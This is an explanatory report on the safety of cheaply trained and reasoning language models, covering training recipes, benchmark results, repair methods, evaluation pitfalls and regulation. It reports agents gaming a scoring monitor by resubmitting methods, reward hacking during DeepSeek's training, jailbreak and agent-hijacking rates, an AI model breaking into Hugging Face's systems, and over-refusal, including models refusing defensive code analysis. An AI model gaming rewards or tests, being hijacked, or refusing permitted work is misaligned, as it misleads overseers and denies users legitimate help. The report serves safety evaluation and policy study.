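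For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods and kept the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. A monitor also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

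The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best dataset, with roughly 2,400 examples, brought the model's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This supports the earlier finding that a small, well-chosen dataset can have a large effect. It does not show that 2,400 examples can replace a company's whole alignment process, because Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same kind of test and only for the ten chosen failures.

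"Well-characterized" in the paper's title limits the claim to failures that someone has already described and built a test for. These include most of what early cheap chatbots got wrong, since many tests exist for harmful requests and jailbreaks. The claim doesn't cover failures that are new, too rare to show up in a test, or too minor in today's models for anyone to have measured. It also doesn't cover failures that appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, because each attempted fix would take days to evaluate.

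Some alignment research has no reliable test and depends on judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing such work could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The research would look convincing, and its users would wrongly believe their model was safe. A small team has fewer people to catch such errors.

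Even for familiar failures, the main experiments lacked two checks. The researchers rejected methods that harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, but screened for over-refusal only in their work on larger models. A small model could therefore have resisted jailbreaks better partly by refusing more requests of all kinds. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning undid much of the safety training, so a team that keeps training a repaired model may have to repair it again.

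## 2025 and 2026: training reasoning models without the harmlessness stage

From early 2025, many small teams wanted to build reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. A common way to train one is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, and the result determines the reward. The team needs no human labels, AI labels or reward model. But a request for help with a crime has no correct answer for the program to check, so this training does not teach the model how to respond to such requests.

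### Rewards from a program

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its open-weight model R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first describe an experimental version called R1-Zero. They took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipped SFT, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and an equally weighted one for putting its reasoning between the right markers. They avoided reward models for these problems because policies learn to exploit such models in long training runs, and retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing power.

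Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in R1-Zero's case. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

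A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a group of 16 gives these advantages:

| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. In full, GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

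min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

The group's average reward replaces PPO's value model. A program also replaces the reward model, which leaves two of PPO's four models: the policy and the earlier model used for the KL penalty. DeepSeek replaced that earlier model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift but did not keep it close to its starting point.

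### How DeepSeek's recipe ended

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, Guo and colleagues used four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions sampled from the model of the second stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.
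4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek included a harmlessness stage. It trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe, and 12,000 of the questions in its reinforcement-learning data were about harm. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, while the safety reward model scored the reasoning as well. DeepSeek used these two reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

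The project's computing cost $294,000, not counting pretraining or early experiments on a smaller model. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, the SFT data for $10,000, and R1's training, including the harmlessness training, for $82,000.

R1 was not especially safe in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions about harm and had GPT-4o grade the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same pretrained model. When the questions were wrapped in jailbreak prompts, the rates were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.

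DeepSeek's own chat service also filters conversations. A keyword list flags risky ones, and DeepSeek-V3 reviews them. With this filter, R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks was 4.3%. The downloadable version of R1 doesn't include the filter, and Guo and colleagues advise anyone who offers the model as a service to build a similar filter. They rate the model's safety without the filter as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's in May 2024.

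### What the cheap versions copied

DeepSeek itself skipped the harmlessness stage for six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. To make them, it only fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from the third stage.

Other teams dropped more steps. TinyZero, a January 2025 project by Berkeley researchers, reproduced R1-Zero's main effect for under $30 by training a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game. It kept only reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Omitting the other steps does no harm in a demonstration that nobody would use as a chatbot.

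Sky-T1, released the same month by the Berkeley group NovaSky, was meant for wider use. NovaSky said the first version cost less than $450 to train. The group fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on about 17,000 examples, mostly mathematics and programming, with reasoning generated by another open model, QwQ. The team left out the reinforcement learning and the safety data.

The Chinese social-media company Weibo reported that its VibeThinker-1.5B cost $7,800, and it focused the training on competition mathematics and programming. A larger version, VibeThinker-3B, followed in 2026 and scored 94.3% on that year's AIME.

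In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 reasoning models, including a later version of Sky-T1 that NovaSky had tuned for shorter reasoning. They used 310 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 250 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. They labeled each response, including its reasoning, with the safety classifier Llama Guard, which had matched human labels on 88% of 272 responses in a trial. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for six of the models.

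| Model | Starting model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.3% | 37.2% |
| R1 distilled, 70B | Llama 3.3 70B chat model | 44.7% | 32.8% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 63.6% | 50.4% |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 80.8% | 51.2% |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 32B chat model | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5 32B chat model | 48.6% | 49.6% |

On plain requests, R1 was much safer than the models distilled from it. The distilled models' lack of a harmlessness stage may explain this, but they are also far smaller, and safety generally improved with size within the R1 family.

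QwQ and Sky-T1 make a better comparison because they have the same size and starting model, and Sky-T1 was trained on reasoning that QwQ wrote. Sky-T1 still gave unsafe responses about 17 times as often. As in the distillation experiments with harmless data, the student did not learn a safe teacher's refusals from examples that contained nothing to refuse. Jiang and colleagues did not test the Qwen chat model, so their figures do not show how much of its safety Sky-T1 lost. QwQ's low rate also shows that a reasoning model can reliably refuse plain harmful requests, although QwQ did much worse on jailbreaks.

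### OLMo 3 at each stage

Released models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which training step affected safety. This is easier with the OLMo 3 family because Ai2 published the intermediate versions. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues at Cognizant's AI laboratory tested 12 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all from one pretrained model. Three belong to a chat branch called Instruct and three to a reasoning branch called Think. Another five, called RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as R1-Zero did.

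Each model gave one answer to each of 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, another public safety test. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers.

| Version | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
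| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| RL-Zero, programming | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% |

SFT, which at Ai2 includes safety data, accounted for most of the reduction in the unsafe rate in both branches. DPO raised the rate again in both branches on both tests, and reinforcement learning then lowered it in three of the four cases.

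The final reasoning model was less safe than the final chat model by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. But the gaps were wider after SFT, at 5.9 and 9.0 points, before either branch had any reinforcement learning. The two branches used different data and had different training goals, so the comparison cannot show that learning to reason caused the gaps.

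The RL-Zero results matter most for a team that copies only the reasoning part of R1. Training on mathematics alone left the unsafe rate close to the pretrained model's, a little lower on one test and a little higher on the other, and the model still complied with more than a third of harmful requests. Training on instruction following lowered the rate a great deal, but the study does not establish why.

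Small differences in the table mean little. When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT model again with the same settings, its rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9%, the same as the final chat model's. The choice of judge matters even more. In a separate check on some of the models, Haiku rated 67% of the general RL-Zero model's answers unsafe, against 50% of the pretrained model's. The figures were 31% and 33% with a GPT model as judge, and 21% and 28% with a newer Claude Opus model. Haiku's strictness may therefore explain much of the worst result in the table. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order overall, so the large gap between models with and without SFT is much more reliable.

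### Turning the reasoning off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can compare the two modes without changing any parameters. Latif and colleagues made this comparison at four model sizes, using the same two tests.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe rate without reasoning | Unsafe rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
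| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Reasoning raised the rate at every size, though for the largest model the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.054). When the researchers also counted harmful content in the reasoning, which users of an open-weight model can read, the increase was larger, at 5 to 13 points. The differences were larger still with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which scored the 8-billion-parameter model at 37% compliance without reasoning and 59% with it.

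This is the clearest evidence that reasoning can make a model less safe, but it concerns how a finished model runs, not what reasoning training does to it. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in the R1 family. Of the settings they tried, the models were safest when forced to skip their reasoning. Forcing them to reason for longer than usual also improved safety, perhaps because it gave them more chances to detect a problem, so harm does not simply increase with the amount of reasoning.

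Their breakdown of the responses suggests how reasoning leads to harm. On plain harmful requests, R1-family models gave unsafe answers only about 4% of the time when their reasoning was safe, but 61% of the time when it was unsafe. In the other 39% of cases with unsafe reasoning, the final answer was safe, so a test of final answers alone would miss the harmful content.

VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe answers more often than the ordinary 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model but less often than Llama's chat model of that size. Of the answers it gave, 18.3% were unsafe on AILuminate and 14.5% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 15.5% and 12.3% for Qwen2.5 and 21.8% and 19.3% for Llama. VibeThinker-3B also failed to finish more than a third of its AILuminate answers because it got stuck repeating itself, not because it refused. With a more usual setting that adds some randomness, it answered 97% of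 the time.

VibeThinker-1.5B was far worse, with unsafe rates of about 54% on both tests. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size was similar, while the Qwen2.5 chat model of that size had rates of 10.8% and 5.7%. Part of this gap may be due to the models the developers started with. DeepSeek, for example, built its model on Qwen2.5-Math, which is specialized for mathematics, rather than on the ordinary chat model.

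### Why the starting point matters

A team can train a reasoning model on its own answers, as in GRPO, or on another model's, as in distillation. The first method may do less damage to a model's existing safety. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used GRPO to train 11 chat models in simulated conversations. Half the simulated users favored bad advice or flattery, such as encouragement to take up smoking. The researchers found that a model's earlier safety training gave it some protection. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes, so a model that seldom gives harmful advice has little of it to reinforce. Training on answers the model didn't write bypasses that protection.

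This would help explain why Sky-T1 did so badly, and it suggests that a small team should start from a safety-trained chat model and use reinforcement learning if it can. But the protection was unreliable. Larger models gave less harmful advice in one of the three simulated settings and became more harmful or sycophantic in the other two. The rewards also came from simulated users' satisfaction, which a model can raise by pleasing them. Pleasing a user doesn't make a mathematics answer correct, so the results may not carry over to training on checkable answers. Models built directly on a raw pretrained model, such as R1-Zero and TinyZero, have no earlier safety training to preserve.

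### Repair and its price

A team can also add safety training after the reasoning training. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 examples of how to reason about a harmful request before answering it. According to the comparison by Latif and colleagues, SFT on these examples raised the average share of safe answers from 45.4% to 93.3% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. STAR-1's developers report an average loss of about 1% on reasoning tests across the models they trained. Jiang and colleagues built a similar dataset and fine-tuned two models on it. Both became safer and kept their performance on six tests of mathematics and programming.

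Huang and colleagues found a greater downside to safety alignment in their 2025 paper *Safety Tax*, describing it in the subtitle as making reasoning models "less reasonable".

The form of the safety data may explain some of this disagreement. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes early experiments that ran reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone. The model soon learned to give a stock refusal, which earned full reward. Its responses became much shorter, its reasoning deteriorated, and it began refusing harmless requests. A refusal needs no reasoning, so a model trained only to refuse may stop reasoning. STAR-1 and the SafeChain dataset avoid this by including reasoning in every example.

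Latif and colleagues tried to repair VibeThinker-3B with only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Their method, ESPG, does not calculate how each parameter should change. At each of 300 steps, it makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to each one's parameters. Each copy answers ten prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 grades the results, giving credit for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The method then moves the model toward the noise that scored well:

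new parameters = current + α · g − α · λ · (current − original)

Here g is the average of the noise, weighted by how well each copy did, and α sets the size of the step. The last term pulls the model back toward the original VibeThinker. With the values the researchers used, it undid 0.5% of the accumulated change at each step. During training, the researchers also gave the model written instructions to refuse harmful requests, and they removed those instructions for the test.

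They tested the result on 200 harmful prompts with eight answers to each, and on 200 mathematics problems.

| Model | Unsafe rate, reasoning included | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B, original | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Same method without the pull toward the original | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO with 1,000 prompts | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG brought the unsafe rate down to about that of the Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size (10.5%), and the trained model solved one fewer mathematics problem out of 200. GRPO had not worked with the same 30 prompts, and the table of advantages shows a possible reason. When the model is instructed to refuse, all eight answers to a harmful prompt may be equally good refusals, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The version in the table had more prompts but generated far fewer answers, so this is not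 a fair comparison of the two methods.

The evidence for ESPG is still thin. The researchers trained one model once, and the judge that graded the test had also supplied the training rewards. They had checked earlier attempts on the same 200 test prompts. They also did not measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement could have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Using thirty prompts also cost more than the small number suggests. The copies wrote 90,000 answers in total, and a harmful prompt usually needed two grades, one for the answer and one for the reasoning, which makes roughly 135,000 judgments. At one cent each, they would cost about $1,350, whereas STAR-1's examples already exist and need only a short fine-tuning run.

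Kim and colleagues put safety into the reasoning training itself, which is closest to what DeepSeek did in its last stage. They started from a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters and briefly trained it with SFT on about 3,600 examples of R1 reasoning about harmful prompts. Then they ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, some harmful, some ordinary and some harmless but dangerous-sounding. For harmful prompts, they based the reward on OpenAI's moderation service. The reward was 1 if the service's highest harm score for the answer was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. For the other prompts, an open reward model scored helpfulness, so the model could no longer get a high reward by refusing everything.

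They compared models on HarmBench under four kinds of attack and on the harmless prompts in XSTest. Their model balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless requests better than Llama's 8-billion-parameter chat model did. It also reasoned for longer about ambiguous requests. Training took 5 to 10 hours on four workstation processors, which would cost $40 to $80 at $2 per processor-hour. A team that can pay for the reasoning stage of a model this small can usually pay for a harmlessness stage too.

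## What small developers test before release

A team on a small budget can afford to test its model's skills. Benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge come with answers, so a program can grade the model's responses. Another language model can grade the quality of its chat replies, as GPT-4 did for Vicuna and Zephyr. The team can get scores to advertise from these tests without hiring anyone.

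Most of the tests that small teams leave out need people. Three raters graded each of Llama 2-Chat's answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. At $5 to $20 a judgment, grading one version of a model this way would cost $30,000 to $120,000, whereas an LLM judge could grade the same answers for less than $20. Red-teaming adds specialists' wages and delays the release.

Small developers are even less able to run tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure how much a model could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. Experts have to design these tests. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), use a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes giving a model ten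 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each.

### What model cards report

Developers who post a model on Hugging Face can describe it in a model card, a page that covers its training, uses and limits. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of these cards, covered all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched 32,111 cards for particular sections.

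| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues used automatic classification to estimate that only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed results, which is about 4% of all cards. These sections could cover any kind of test, so the share reporting a safety test was presumably smaller still, but the researchers did not count it. Their data also predates the first low-budget chatbots and includes many models, such as image classifiers, that don't take requests they could refuse.

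Writing the model card is not the obstacle to documenting a model. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes.

Later surveys are much smaller but address the question more directly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards gave evaluation metrics. Many also mentioned safety evaluation, but few described it in depth. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Such material can be a warning that is not based on a test, like the one on Zephyr's card.

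Large developers leave gaps too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation of ten model families released in 2025, each the most downloaded from its organization. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included a test of deliberately retraining the model to cause harm. None mentioned releasing the model in stages.

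Casper and colleagues looked only for safeguards especially relevant to open-weight models, so they did not count ordinary tests with harmful requests. DeepSeek's R1 has no entry in any of their five categories, although DeepSeek did test it on harmful requests. Casper and colleagues also caution that developers may not report everything they do.

Nearly everyone in these surveys' recent samples reports performance, but detailed safety results are uncommon even for popular models. None of the surveys shows how many small teams run a safety test.

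Some open developers test much more. *Apertus 1.5* is a fully open multilingual model from a Swiss public research project with far more computing power than most university groups. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers run standard safety benchmarks on every release candidate and then review it by hand, and a single serious risk can block the release. They also give outside testers early access, including to copies with the refusals removed, so that the testers can see what the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse.

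### How a cheap safety test goes wrong

The cheapest way to score a safety test is to search the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". An answer with one of these phrases counts as a refusal, and any other answer counts as unsafe. The alternative is to read each answer and judge whether it would really help someone cause harm.

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 harmful requests, with these invented results:

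| Kind of answer | Model A | Model B | Unsafe by phrase search? | Unsafe by real help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a stock phrase | 50 | 50 | No | No |
| Refuses in other words | 15 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Apologizes, then gives real help | 10 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Goes along but gives nothing useful | 15 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gives real help without apologizing | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **Unsafe rate by phrase search** | **40%** | **20%** | | |
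| **Unsafe rate by real help** | **20%** | **40%** | | |

Phrase search makes model B look twice as safe as model A, although model B gives harmful help twice as often. Model B's pattern of opening with a refusal and then giving harmful help is realistic, because most of the harmful answers that WildGuard missed when it served as a reward also opened with a refusal.

CAISI reports both the share of answers that fully comply and how much relevant detail the answers contain. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, found that jailbreaks often reduced the detail in answers. A jailbreak can therefore get past a refusal and still give the user less detail than a direct question would have.

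An LLM judge avoids the crudest errors of phrase search, but judges differ in strictness, as the three that graded OLMo 3's answers did. A team can correct for this if it reads a sample of the answers itself. Let p be the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The judge will then flag a share

q = s · p + f · (1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f)

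If a judge flags 20% of all answers, catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, the true rate of unsafe answers is about 14%. This correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate, which can differ between models. A team comparing two models should at least use the same judge for both and read a sample of answers from each.

A model can pass a small safety test by luck. If it gives no unsafe answers to n prompts, its true unsafe rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is about 10% for 30 prompts and 3% for 100. These limits assume that the prompts are typical of what users will ask, which is rarely true of a benchmark.

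A team that relies on one benchmark can also miss a whole type of misuse. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 single requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and the model refused none. CAISI suggests that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request is not framed as openly malicious. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as 26% by the same formula, but the contrast with the single requests is still large.

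Another problem is that small teams train on test prompts that have been public for years, such as AdvBench and Anthropic's red-team questions, or on datasets derived from them. A model may then learn to refuse the familiar wording but not the same request phrased differently. A filter for shared runs of words, like Ai2's, does not fully prevent this. CAISI keeps its own safeguard questions private.

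CAISI's coding results for GLM-5.2 hint at how much familiarity with public test problems can matter. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, rated the model's coding between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on a private test. Familiarity with the public problems could explain why the gap was larger on the private test, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

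### What government testers found

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

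The announcement presents the work as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, which is some reason for caution. But DeepSeek's own test of the original R1 gave a similar result, an unsafe rate of 85.9% under jailbreaks.

Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, agent security or cyber capabilities when CAISI assessed the model in July 2026. CAISI found that none of the publicly known agent-hijacking attacks worked on it. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than the US models. A model can therefore be safe in some respects even if its developer reports no safety results.

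Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks in their simulations. The table gives the results for the simulated company network.

| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
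|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The testers turned off the US companies' external filters for this comparison, so it measures ability and does not show whether the public versions would have refused.

In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, by contrast, the US models had their filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it. Part of the gap may therefore come from filters rather than training. Filters had also made a large difference for R1. For someone deciding whether to download a model, though, the version without a filter is the one that matters.

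These companies are not small developers. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, and investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. A university group has a tiny fraction of those resources and usually trains far smaller models, which government testers don't examine, so its models could handle harmful requests better or worse than these companies' models do.

The evaluations are still relevant to small teams. Z.ai could easily have afforded to run and publish safeguard tests, so a shortage of money cannot explain every missing result. Many small teams also build on models from these companies and may inherit those models' weaknesses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

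### Who has to test

The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't require a university group to test a chatbot before posting it online. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover only developers of "frontier models", meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explain that this total includes later modifications as well as the original training. Both laws also have a separate class for large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research.

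Small teams are far below the computing threshold. Ai2 trained its main Olmo 3 model on 1,024 processors for 56 days. Even if each processor had performed 10¹⁵ operations a second the whole time, which is about the most such chips can do, the total would have been 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the threshold.

It is less clear whether the laws apply to teams that modify a very large model. The total includes the original training, so even a light fine-tune of a model above the threshold produces another model above it. The laws apply to those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, and it is debatable whether fine-tuning counts. A company that only hosts a model or builds an application on it has not trained a model.

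Even if fine-tuning counts, a small team would have limited duties. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. The report covers basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments.

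California legislators changed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They dropped independent audits, excluded models below the computing threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Z.ai's 2025 revenue would have put it just above the original revenue threshold.

The EU AI Act applies to smaller developers but requires little of most of them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Below that level, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source license is exempt from most of the documentation duties, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.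 Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original, which very few fine-tuning runs approach.

The US government tests some open-weight models, but it has exempted American ones from its main program. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reports that only makers of closed US models with leading hacking abilities would submit them. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (Reuters, 2026) cites two sources for the broader claim that the government will not safety-test any open-weight models. Weeks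 earlier, CAISI had evaluated GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 under a presidential plan for it to assess leading Chinese models.

By November the testing body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

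### Should small teams be exempt?

Much of the case for an exemption rests on marginal risk, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Far stronger open-weight models are free to download, so a university's 7-billion-parameter chatbot gives a criminal little that is new. Testing whether it could help with weapons would use up a small budget to confirm what its size already suggests. If testing were expensive and compulsory, some groups would stop releasing models, and other researchers would have fewer to study.

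In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. Hall also describes a case in which refusals hindered defense. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models. They refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model.

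Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, points out in the same article that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, such as what an agent has permission to do. Testing the model alone may therefore reveal little about the safety of a particular product, which is a good reason to test products too. But a downloadable model can end up in thousands of products, and only its developer can test it before any of them exist.

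An exemption is hardest to justify for teams that modify a model. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, as the distillation experiments showed. The original developer's tests no longer apply to the modified model, but users may assume that they do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends new tests of the affected parts whenever the training data, the post-training method or the model's access to tools changes materially. It also scales the most demanding checks to a model's capability, so a weak model would not need the same checks as a leading one.

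Computing power and revenue also won't always be good guides to capability. VibeThinker-3B, for example, is very good at competition mathematics despite its small size. Mathematical skill is not dangerous in itself, but a cutoff based on training cost could miss a small model that had learned a dangerous skill from a larger one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns of a related gap in Europe, where closed models could face strict scrutiny while equally capable open-weight models get little. Developers can't recall a downloadable model if a problem emerges after release.

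The two sides are mostly arguing about different tests. It makes sense to exempt a small team with a weak model from dangerous-capability tests and outside audits, but skipping a basic check of whether the model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones is much harder to justify. An LLM judge can grade 1,000 answers for about $10, and the team can read a sample itself. A team that fine-tunes an existing model can also run the same prompts on the original and on its own version to get a direct estimate of what its training changed.

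Making this check a legal duty would be awkward, because anyone can upload a model anonymously from anywhere. Hosting sites are better placed to encourage it. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face host so many models that testing them all would be hard, and that testing them after deliberate tampering would take even more resources. As a simpler first step, a site could require every chat model's card to include a line giving the safety test, the scoring rule and the result, or saying "not tested".
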